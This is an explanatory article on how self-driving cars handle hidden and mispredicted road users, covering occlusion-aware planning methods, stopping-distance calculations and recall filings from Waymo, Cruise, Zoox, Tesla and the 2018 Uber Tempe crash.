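On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, released preliminary findings on 3 March. According to its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and was driving north, empty, at 17 mph (7.6 m/s). Five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked round its front and crossed the road quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The car braked but hit her near its front right headlight; she had come from its left, so she had already crossed most of its width. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

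The NTSB based this account on video from a school surveillance camera and from the car. It differs in one detail from the notice opening NHTSA's own investigation (NHTSA, 2026), which describes the SUV as double-parked instead of waiting in a queue. The notice also mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, so there were reasons for caution whichever description of the SUV is right.

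Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) makes three claims that the preliminary findings neither confirm nor contradict:

- The system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge.
- The car had slowed to under 6 mph by the time it touched her.
- A fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The federal crash record, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13850*, also lists a speed of 6 mph, but Waymo submitted that record itself, so it is not a second measurement.

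The comparison with a human driver comes from a model that Waymo describes as peer-reviewed, though Waymo's post doesn't give the model's assumed reaction time or braking. If both drivers brake at 6 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 4.2 m and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.5 m. The claimed advantage is then braking about 0.35 seconds earlier, which is quite believable for a computer. But the comparison appears to start both drivers at 17 mph, and a careful person might have driven more slowly past a queue of cars outside a school.

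On Waymo's figures, a car with the same reactions and braking would have stopped before reaching the child if it had been travelling at 15 mph instead of 17 mph. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over each metre. At any given braking rate, a car that started at $\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9$ mph would therefore have stopped in the distance the real car took to slow to 6 mph. The slower car would also have covered less ground before it started to brake. This calculation uses rounded numbers and is not an NTSB finding.

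The crash took place in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 m) beyond the end of a 15-mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. It may have been, but a car accelerating at 2 m/s² gets from 15 to 17 mph in about 3 m, so it could have left the slower zone at the limit and still had room to do what the NTSB describes. The agency had not determined the probable cause when it released its findings.

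### The highest safe speed when the view ends

A driver who wants to be sure of stopping within the clear road ahead must satisfy

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = d$$

at the highest safe speed $v$. The first term is the distance covered during the reaction time $t$, the second is the braking distance at deceleration $a$, and $d$ is the length of road in view. Solving for $v$ gives

$$v = -at + \sqrt{(at)^2 + 2ad}$$

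With 20 m of clear road, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a vehicle can travel at up to about 12.8 m/s (46 km/h) and still stop within the clear distance. It travels 6.4 m before braking and 13.6 m while braking. With 10 m of clear road, the safe speed is 8.4 m/s, so halving the view reduces the speed by about a third.

This calculation covers only an obstacle that stands still just beyond the visible road. Suppose instead that the street is a single lane between parked cars, and that a hidden vehicle is coming the other way at speed $u$ without braking. It keeps moving for the whole $t + v/a$ seconds that the ego vehicle needs to stop, so the two vehicles share the 20 m:

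$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + u\left(t + \frac{v}{a}\right) = d$$

The highest safe speed is then 8.6 m/s if the hidden vehicle is travelling at 5 m/s, and 5.7 m/s if it is travelling at 10 m/s. Even at those speeds, the ego vehicle stops only as the other one reaches it, so something still has to make the other driver brake.

Crossing traffic differs because the ego vehicle can stop before it reaches the other vehicle's path. At 7.2 m/s, it needs about 8 m to stop, so the last point where it can start braking is 8 m before the crossing lane. To clear the lane from there, it must travel 17 m (the 8 m, the lane's 4 m width and its own 5 m length), which takes 2.4 seconds at a steady speed. A hidden car at 10 m/s covers about 24 m in that time. The ego vehicle may therefore continue past the last braking point only if it can see at least 24 m down the side street from there.

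### Reachable sets of hypothetical vehicles

Planners based on reachable sets automate this reasoning for any road layout. A reachable set contains all the places that a road user could occupy by a given time, under stated limits on its motion. The planner first assumes that a vehicle might be anywhere it cannot see, including right at the edge of the visible area. It then moves these hypothetical vehicles forward in time at every speed and acceleration that physics and the traffic rules allow. Finally, it deletes the ones that would by now have come into view. In a slightly simplified form of the notation of Nyberg and colleagues, the set $H$ of possible hidden road users develops as

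$$H_{t+\Delta t} = \mathcal{R}(H_t \cup Y_t,\ \Delta t) \setminus V_{t+\Delta t}$$

Here $Y_t$ is the set of road users now in view, who may become hidden, $\mathcal{R}$ gives every state that a road user could reach within $\Delta t$, and $V_{t+\Delta t}$ is everything the vehicle can see at time $t+\Delta t$. The two steps match the prediction and correction of a POMDP belief, except that a set records only whether a state is possible, not how probable it is.

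Using reachable sets instead of probabilities has an advantage when the danger is rare, because a reachable set always includes a car that might be hidden. Many POMDP planners sample possible futures, and the samples can miss the car. If there is a 1% chance of a hidden car, a planner that draws 64 futures has a 53% chance of drawing none that contains it, and it would then plan as if the road were empty.

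A planner that keeps track of possible hidden vehicles can rule out many of them by discarding any that would have come into view by now. Suppose a parked lorry hides 12 m of a lane, and the ego vehicle has watched both ends of the hidden stretch for three seconds and seen nothing enter or leave. The stretch could still contain a stationary car, but not one passing through at 15 m/s, which would have emerged within 0.8 seconds. If cars accelerate at no more than 3 m/s², a hidden car could emerge at about 8.5 m/s at most, by starting from rest at the far end. A planner without this memory would have to allow for a car emerging at full speed for as long as the lorry stood there.

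The last element is a fallback, usually braking to a stop. The vehicle takes an action only if it could then carry out the fallback without entering any place a hidden road user could reach. If it finds no further action that passes this test, it performs the fallback it has already checked. The vehicle therefore stays safe from one step to the next, provided that it starts in a safe state and the sets include everything that could happen.

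### Hope for the best, prepare for the worst

Such a check often serves as a filter. An ordinary planner proposes a path, and the filter replaces it with the fallback when the path is unsafe. But the planner doesn't account for the filter, so the car keeps going at full speed until the filter makes it brake hard.

Nyberg and colleagues build the check into the planning itself. They use contingency planning, in which a vehicle prepares both an intended path and an alternative in case something goes wrong. Every 0.2 seconds, their planner looks five seconds ahead in five stages, trying 128 possible speed changes from each plan it has kept. To pass a stage, a plan must avoid collisions if visible traffic behaves as predicted and nobody emerges (the "hope"), and at the end of the stage the vehicle must still have a fallback against everything in the reachable sets (the "prepare"). To limit the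 number of plans, the planner keeps only the best one in each of 32 speed ranges. The vehicle then follows the plan with the smoothest ride and the least deviation from its desired speed.

At every stage, the planner also works out what the vehicle could see from its new position if nobody had appeared. It can therefore plan to drive faster where the view will have opened up, or to slow down gently before the view closes. Unlike QMDP, it assumes the vehicle will have only the information its sensors would provide from that position.

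The test was a simulated single-lane road with a crest that reduces the visible distance from 50 m to 15 m. The ego vehicle starts at 14 m/s and would like to do 15 m/s. It brakes at up to 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so at 15 m/s it needs 25.5 m to stop, and with 15 m in view its highest safe speed is about 11.3 m/s. Nyberg and colleagues ran three versions of the planner, each with an empty road and with a stationary vehicle hidden behind the crest:

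| Planner | Empty road | Stationary vehicle behind the crest |
|---|---|---|
| No account of hidden areas | Stays close to the desired speed | Cannot stop in time |
| Same planner with a safety filter | Emergency braking after about 2 s, then rapid acceleration until the filter intervenes again | Stops just in time |
| Contingency planner | Slows down early, without the filter intervening | Stops in time |

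The result agrees with the stopping rule and shows that planning ahead removes the abrupt braking. The experiment is small, though. The planner controls only speed, the position of the crest is known in advance, and all other traffic is ahead in the same lane. The three Waymo collisions at intersections motivated the work, but Nyberg and colleagues did not simulate any of them.

### Two planners from 2025

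*Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also prepares two paths at once, but uses the reachable sets to calculate a risk score. It assumes that a "phantom" vehicle is equally likely to be anywhere in the hidden stretch of a lane and to have any constant speed up to 10 m/s. The score at each point reflects how many of these phantoms could reach it within four seconds, and increases with the length of the hidden stretch.

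The planner turns the score into a speed limit. The limit falls linearly from its highest value at zero risk to its lowest at a threshold of 60 for the "exploration" path and 40 for the fallback. A score of 30 therefore lowers the limit halfway to its minimum for exploration and three-quarters of the way for the fallback. The two paths are identical for the first half second, so the vehicle can start driving before it has to choose between them. Because an engineer sets the thresholds, the speed limit isn't a guarantee against every possible phantom in Nyberg and colleagues' sense.

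In a simulated junction with ten other vehicles, this planner got through in 12.5 seconds, compared with 16.4 and 17.9 seconds for two existing planners. Those two almost stopped, while the new one never dropped below 1.64 m/s. A version that ignored hidden areas crashed. Zheng and colleagues tuned the competing planners for the same conditions, but the comparison covers only one junction layout. They also drove a one-tenth-scale robot car through a model junction, where it slowed from about 0.5 to 0.28 m/s before the blind corner and then accelerated. The published thresholds for that run are reversed, with 4.5 for exploration and 6 for the fallback, which would make the fallback the faster path and may be a misprint.

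The second planner openly accepts some risk. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, use repeated simulation to estimate $\Psi$, the probability that the vehicle will avoid a collision over the next ten seconds, for each combination of position $p$ and speed $v$. The designer chooses a tolerable risk $\epsilon$. While $\Psi$ is above $1-\epsilon$, the vehicle drives normally. When it isn't, the controller makes the smallest change to the acceleration $u$ that satisfies

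$$\frac{\partial \Psi}{\partial v}u + \frac{\partial \Psi}{\partial p}v \ \ge\ -\alpha\big(\Psi - (1-\epsilon)\big)$$

The left side is the rate at which the probability of safety changes. The paper uses $\alpha(h) = 0.2h$, so with a target of 0.90 and a current value of 0.85, the probability has to rise by at least 0.01 per second.

The controller's tests used the CARLA simulator, where pedestrians step out from behind a parked truck at random times and cross at 1 m/s. Each entry below gives the travel time and the share of 50 runs that had no collision.

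| Controller | Start at 180 m, 2 m/s | Start at 120 m, 6 m/s | Start at 60 m, 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 98%, 26.9 s | 98%, 23.5 s | 100%, 11.2 s |
| Brakes at any estimated risk | 100%, 55.5 s | 98%, 31.4 s | 98%, 22.6 s |
| Always stops at the junction | 96%, 34.6 s | 96%, 28.8 s | 98%, 25.3 s |
| Worst-case planner with reachable sets | 94%, 38.3 s | 90%, 29.2 s | 82%, 27.5 s |
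| TransFuser | 53%, 33.8 s | 70%, 19.1 s | 80%, 8.3 s |

The new controller met its targets of 90% or 95% and was faster than the other three cautious methods. Fifty runs are too few to rank those methods by safety, because one collision in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.05% and 11%. Even avoiding a collision 98% of the time would be terrible on a street, since the car would hit someone at one in fifty junctions of this kind on average. The designer can set a much smaller $\epsilon$, but estimating a one-in-a-million risk by simulation takes millions of runs for every position and speed, plus a correct model of how often pedestrians appear.

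TransFuser, a learned driving policy, was trained to imitate an expert that had information about the scene that TransFuser lacked, which may explain its collisions. Wang and colleagues suggest another cause, that the test scene differed from the training data. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### The objection that worst-case planners are too cautious

Both 2025 teams complain that planning for the worst case makes vehicles needlessly slow. *Occlusion-Aware Consistent Model Predictive Control for Robot Navigation in Occluded Obstacle-Dense Environments* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism. Its robot plans several paths in parallel, each assuming a different top speed for whatever is hidden. The CARLA results partly support the criticism, since the planner with reachable sets took 38.3 seconds and the probabilistic controller took 26.9. The 55.5-second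 result is weaker evidence because that controller applies a fixed burst of braking whenever the estimated risk is above zero.

Nyberg and colleagues reply that much of the excess caution comes from planning as though the view will never improve. For example, a car may be 30 m from a junction with a side street that comes into view 8 m before the crossing. A planner that treats the side street as permanently hidden must plan a full stop. One that accounts for the future view can plan to reach the 8 m point at 7.2 m/s, which is slow enough to stop from there, and to continue if it then sees at least 24 m of empty side street. Both plans are equally safe, but the second normally doesn't require a stop.

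This answers the objection in situations where driving on improves the view. Driving on doesn't improve the view on the crest, so a vehicle that can see 15 m has to slow to about 11.3 m/s however it plans. Planning ahead only makes the slowing smoother. Nyberg and colleagues report no travel times, so we don't know how much time their planner saves over a filter.

Pedestrians make the objection much harder to answer. Suppose a child steps out between two stopped cars, 1 m from the ego vehicle's path, and runs at 3 m/s. She reaches the path in a third of a second. To be certain of not hitting her wherever she appears, the ego vehicle must be able to stop within the distance it would otherwise cover in that time. With braking at 6 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, it can travel at no more than 1.6 m/s, a walking pace. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, no speed is low enough. A vehicle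 with a strict guarantee would have to crawl past every queue of stopped cars, so in practice the designer has to leave such children out of the guarantee or accept some risk of hitting one. If the designer accepts the risk, the approach speed still determines how bad the collision is.

### What the guarantees depend on

A reachable set protects only against the road users its designer included. Nyberg and colleagues promise to avoid hidden traffic that obeys the rules. Zheng and colleagues use phantoms that stay in their lanes, and they acknowledge that this limits the method where there are pedestrians. Neither description fits a child who crosses between two cars in the middle of a block, as in Santa Monica. Similarly, a planner that assumes hidden drivers turning left always give way would leave out the kind of car that the Waymo vehicle hit in Phoenix.

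Speeding has the same effect. In the side-street example, 24 m of clear view was enough when the approaching car was doing 10 m/s. A car doing 14 m/s could be just out of sight and arrive in 1.7 seconds, but the ego vehicle needs 2.4 seconds to get clear. The designer can assume a higher top speed for other cars, but the ego vehicle must then drive more slowly at every blind junction.

Safety also depends on how accurately the planner models the ego vehicle. In the CARLA comparison, the planner that uses reachable sets collided in up to 18% of runs, even though its design allows for the worst case. Wang and colleagues attribute some of these collisions to errors in the planner's model of how the vehicle moves. A wet road can also make the model wrong. If braking drops from 6 to 4 m/s², the safe speed with 20 m of clear road falls from 12.8 to 10.8 m/s, and a planner still set for dry asphalt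 will drive too fast.

The most demanding assumption is perfect detection within the line of sight. Nyberg and colleagues make it explicitly to study hidden areas separately from perception errors. Zheng and colleagues assume that the vehicle accurately detects the free space in its view. Their robot experiments did not test this assumption, because an external motion-capture system tracked the robot and the obstacles with millimetre accuracy.

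A missed detection is especially harmful here because the planner rules out vehicles in any visible space where the detector reports nothing. If the detector misses a car in plain view, the planner may accelerate into a space it has wrongly guaranteed to be empty. Nyberg and colleagues suggest shrinking the assumed field of view by a small margin, so that the planner treats the outer edge of the view as hidden. On the crest, shortening the view from 15 m to 13 m would lower the safe speed from 11.3 to 10.4 m/s, which is an acceptable reduction. The margin covers errors about where the view ends, but it doesn't help when the detector misses a car in the middle of the view.

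## Vehicles in view that were missed or misjudged

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph (4.5 m/s). The car braked late because its software wrongly predicted what the bus would do next. The back of the bus was in plain view, so treating the edge of the view as hidden would not have helped.

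### The Cruise car and the articulated bus

The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with NHTSA, the bus was pulling out of a stop ahead of the car, and the car initially had both sections in view. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section blocked the view of its front section. The bus then slowed, but the software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would move with it.

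Cruise's blog post *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the car had seen the front section earlier and identified the bus as a vehicle that bends, so the software predicted a path for the front and assumed that the rear would follow it. This is sensible while both sections are visible, since the front of a turning bus shows where the rear will go. But once the front was hidden, the software predicted its path without new measurements, and the car reacted to that prediction instead of to the rear section, which it could see slowing.

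Such an error starts small and grows quickly. Suppose a bus travelling at 5 m/s brakes at 1.5 m/s², but the software predicts that it will keep its speed. The predicted position is wrong by 0.75 m after one second, 3 m after two and 6.75 m after three.

The car had the information it needed to correct the prediction. The rear of a bus can't slow down for long while the front drives on, so the rear's deceleration was also evidence that the front was slowing. Updating a belief about the whole bus with Bayes' rule would have lowered the estimated speed of both sections. Cruise said that the prediction for the front affected the prediction for the rear, but gave no indication that measurements of the rear corrected the prediction for the front.

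Cruise says the error could happen only if the car had already seen both sections of the bus, so a car that had seen only the rear might have treated it as an ordinary bus and braked in time. The bus also had to slow down within a few seconds of its front section going out of view, presumably because the software stopped relying on the old observation after that. Remembering a vehicle that had gone out of sight improved the prediction in the earlier example of the van and the hidden slow car, but here the software gave an old observation more weight than a current one.

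Cruise doesn't give the car's approach speed or say how late it braked, but the delay may have been short. If the bus had stopped and the car was braking at 6 m/s², the car needed only another 1.7 m to avoid the collision. At 20 mph, a car covers that distance in about 0.2 seconds.

Cruise released the faulty code on 12 January 2023. It installed an update on all affected vehicles on 25 March, two days after the crash, and reported that the problem did not recur in its tests. Neither document describes what the update changed. Cruise may have corrected how the software links the two sections, or it may have added a special rule for articulated buses, which would help less with other unusual vehicles.

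### Two collisions with the same towed pickup

Two Waymo cars made a related error in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a tow truck pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along a shared turn lane in the middle of the road, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds and caused no injuries.

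Waymo (2024) blames a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck, which led the software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. One plausible explanation is that the software predicted the pickup would move in the direction its body or wheels were pointing, as almost all vehicles do. If a towed vehicle moves at 10 m/s with its body turned 20 degrees from its direction of travel, a prediction along the line of its body would be 6.8 m too far to one side after two seconds, or about two lanes. A car using that prediction could wrongly calculate that its own lane would clear. Waymo doesn't say which way its software predicted the pickup would go, so this explanation is a guess.

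The second collision shows why errors across a fleet are not independent. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they encounter the same unusual object, just as one detector may miss the same car in frame after frame. Waymo began updating its fleet nine days after the collisions.

### An overconfident prediction in Las Vegas

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), when a car edges out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops, the robotaxi makes an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car will continue into the lane, and plans its path accordingly. By the time the prediction proves wrong, the robotaxi can't avoid a collision.

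In Zoox's account of the crash, reported by James (2025) in *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident*, the robotaxi slowed and steered right, then braked hard as the other car stopped. The software had presumably predicted that the other car would keep moving and leave room for the robotaxi to pass behind it. As in the bus crash, the predicted movement didn't happen.

A planner can tolerate some wrong predictions if it allows for them. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the other car will pull out and a 10% chance that it will stop. A contingency planner like that of Nyberg and colleagues could prepare to pass behind the car while keeping enough room to brake if the car stops. A planner that treats the 90% chance as a certainty might not keep that room.

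Zoox found through simulation and analysis that the error would occur only above 40 mph. Stopping distance may be part of the reason. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a vehicle needs about 36 m to stop from 40 mph but only 16 m from 25 mph. The faster vehicle has to choose a response earlier, when the other driver may not have decided what to do. Two days after the crash, Zoox resumed driverless operation only in areas where speeds stayed below 40 mph. It finished updating the software a week later.

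### A fallen rider beside a stopped robotaxi

A month later, Zoox again recalled 270 vehicles, this time for a detection failure. On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell right beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but didn't touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision.

According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a robotaxi that was stopped or moving at less than 0.5 m/s could lose track of a person lying in certain places next to it and drive off. Zoox considers this highly unlikely at higher speeds. A separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff, but it would not respond to someone who fell without touching the vehicle.

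This error needs almost the opposite remedy from the bus crash. In that crash, the Cruise car should have given less weight to an old observation because new measurements contradicted it. But a robotaxi that has just detected a person on the ground should keep that person in its list when the detections stop, because someone lying beside a vehicle is far more likely to have dropped out of sensor coverage than to have vanished. A simple rule about how long to keep old observations can't handle both cases, so the software has to determine whether a missing detection is evidence that the space is empty.

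### Following distances that don't depend on predictions

A planner can protect itself against bad predictions by leaving enough room for whatever the vehicle ahead might do. This is the idea behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum gap is

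$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at $a$ throughout the response time and then brakes at only $b_r$, while the front car brakes at $b_f$, the hardest braking considered possible. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

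Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s when the front car starts braking at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 10.25 m during the response time and 55.1 m while braking. The front car covers 25 m before it stops, so the required gap is 40.4 m.

If the front car is actually travelling at 18 m/s, it stops in 20.25 m and the required gap is 45.1 m. A rear car that overestimates this speed by 2 m/s and keeps a gap of 40.4 m is 4.75 m too close. In the formula's worst case, it would hit the stopped front car at about 6.2 m/s (14 mph). The rear car could still avoid the collision by braking harder than 4 m/s², but the formula no longer guarantees its safety.

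An error in the measured gap affects the margin just as directly. If the front car is 3 m closer than the sensors indicate, the margin shrinks by 3 m. If the detector misses the front car altogether, the planner has no gap to check.

The formula does protect against the kind of prediction that misled the Cruise car. With the same settings, a car travelling at 8 m/s needs a gap of 12.8 m behind a bus moving at 5 m/s and 14.4 m behind a stopped bus. The required gap changes little because the formula already allows for the bus to brake hard. In the crash, the bus pulled out in front of the car, so the gap may have been too short from the start. RSS would then require the car to brake, whatever path the software predicted for the front of the bus.

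An engineer can allow for measurement errors by having the planner assume the lowest plausible speed for the car ahead. If an estimate of 20 m/s could be 2 m/s too high, the planner would use 18 m/s and keep a gap of 45.1 m. This works only if the error stays within the assumed range, and glare or fog can make a sensor much less accurate than it was in testing.

### When the system may not know that it sees poorly

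Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, relies entirely on cameras to detect the road ahead. After Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system" meant to recognise when the cameras are working poorly. NHTSA is investigating whether that system fails to recognise reduced visibility and warn the driver.

In the earlier example of a car that may be in the next lane, one empty frame lowered the probability from 20% to 2.6%. Suppose glare reduces the detector's chance of finding a real car from 90% to 30%, with everything else unchanged. The same empty frame should then lower the probability only to about 16%. A system that doesn't detect the glare would still calculate 2.6%, about a sixth of what it should be.

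NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes. By the time it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine incidents, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed, the system either didn't detect common conditions that impaired its visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that six further crashes are under review.

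Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if it had been installed in the cars. Tesla has also claimed that a newer technique, "direct photon counting", eliminates the loss of camera performance caused by glare. When NHTSA upgraded the inquiry, it didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it. The agency also thinks limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

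NHTSA (2026) opened an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. In a letter dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and which conditions it can't recognise at all. It also asked for detection distances in fog, smoke and glare. The answers would show whether the system can detect its own loss of vision early enough to be useful.

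In the letter, NHTSA also asked whether changes that reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility had made the system miss more real hazards. Any warning threshold involves this compromise. If a system is too sensitive, it will warn about harmless haze until drivers stop paying attention, but reducing its sensitivity may leave them without a warning in fog that hides a stopped car. The agency also asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

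An FSD driver must watch the road and can often see fog or glare, but can't easily judge how much these conditions impair the cameras. NHTSA says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD's abilities were reduced or that they had to intervene.

Tesla had to answer the letter by 12 August 2026. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October 2026, described the inquiry as still under way. NHTSA has not established that the alleged defect exists, although it must conduct an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall.

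### What outsiders can learn from the filings

Perception software lists the nearby road users, then prediction software estimates where they will go, and planning software chooses the vehicle's path. Public documents rarely contain enough detail to show which of the three failed. The standard recall form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo's report and Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) both fill it with "NR", for "not reported".

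| Incident | Vehicles recalled | Time from incident to completed update | Entry for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, articulated bus | 300 | 2 days | Not reported |
| Waymo, towed pickup | 444 | 32 days | Not reported |
| Zoox, car in driveway | 270 | 9 days | Overconfident prediction above 40 mph |
| Zoox, fallen rider | 270 | 13 days | Missed detection below 0.5 m/s |

The companies do describe the errors elsewhere on the forms, and in the first three cases they blame prediction, but that explanation is incomplete. Waymo's description fits two possibilities. Its software may have measured the pickup's angle correctly and applied the wrong model of its motion, or it may have failed to recognise that the tow truck was pulling the pickup. Cruise's planner could also have avoided the bus despite the bad prediction if it had given more weight to the slowing rear section.

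The right fix depends on these differences. If Waymo's software already had the pickup's position and angle right, a better detector would not have helped. If the software had failed to connect the pickup with the tow truck, neither would a better model of how a lone pickup moves. The companies have the sensor recordings needed to tell what went wrong, but they did not include them in the public filings.

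Crash records on driver-assistance systems can be even less informative. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) ask how much the public can learn from redacted federal records. Without details of what the system detected and when, a researcher can't tell whether it missed a vehicle or detected the vehicle and made a bad decision.

### Setting the incidents against the distance driven

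A detailed account of one crash doesn't show how common the error is. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072*, about an earlier defect, is unusually useful because it counts the occasions when the error could have occurred. Cruise cars had made more than 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic, and in one of them the car braked hard mid-turn. With only one event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about one in 22,000 turns and one in 5 million.

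Cruise's figure for the bus crash is less useful. The company says that its cars had driven over 1 million miles without a driver and had no other collision of this kind. However, the faulty code had been in use for only ten weeks, so miles driven before 12 January 2023 don't show how often it fails. Cruise did not publish the more relevant number, which is how often cars running that code followed an articulated bus whose front section had just gone out of view.

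Fleet crash rates address the broader question of whether driverless cars crash less often than people do over the same distance. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, compared 56.7 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in similar vehicles, on similar types of road and in the same areas. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving an injury, an airbag deployment or a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

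A difference that large is hard to explain away, but the researchers work for Waymo, and the company supplied the mileage. The human crash rate is also partly an estimate, because people don't report every minor crash to the police, whereas driverless companies must report theirs to NHTSA. Adjusting the human rate upwards for missing reports makes the driverless fleet look better. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers. That is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries a fleet prevents on today's roads, but it doesn't show that the fleet drives better than a sober, attentive person.

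Deaths are too rare for a comparison of fatality rates over this distance. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation study *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. That is nearly five times the distance in Kusano and colleagues' study.

For misjudged vehicles, the main limitation of injury statistics is that they leave out collisions that hurt no one. Neither the bus crash nor the two collisions with the pickup injured anyone, so none of them would count in an injury rate. Yet the same prediction error at a higher speed could have caused a serious crash. Insurance claims cover some minor crashes like these. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), researchers at Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found 88% fewer property damage claims over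 25.3 million Waymo miles than expected from human drivers.

A fleet can also have a low average crash rate while its software has an undiscovered defect. The Waymo software covered by the pickup recall had been in use since March 2022, about 21 months before the two collisions. During that time, the defect had little or no effect on the fleet's crash rate because the cars so rarely came up behind a vehicle towed that way. When one such vehicle appeared in Phoenix, two Waymo cars hit it within minutes of each other.

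## The 2018 Tempe crash and the cost of late information

No one was injured in the bus and pickup collisions, but a similar prediction error led an Uber test vehicle to hit and kill a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted with an experimental driving system, and a safety operator sat at the wheel. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the SUV hit her at 39 mph (17.4 m/s).

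The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists what the system recorded in those seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
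| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, directly ahead |

At 1.5 seconds, the system planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible.

### A new object at every reclassification

The system used a road user's earlier positions to help predict their path, but it stopped using those positions whenever it changed the object's classification. Each reclassification left the system with a position but no speed. A person walking at 1.4 m/s moves 4.2 m in three seconds, which is easy to distinguish from standing still. At that speed, Herzberg would have moved only 14 cm in the 0.1 seconds after the system first classified her as a bicycle.

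The lost history only partly explains the wrong predictions. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the system had kept the same classification long enough to have some history, but its prediction was still wrong because it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It could have used the pedestrian's observed speed to predict that she would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

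Herzberg was on the planner's list of road users almost the whole time, but as something either standing still or travelling along the next lane, and neither called for braking. The planner did not receive the information that someone was moving into the SUV's path until 4.4 seconds after the first detection, even though the sensors had reported no fault.

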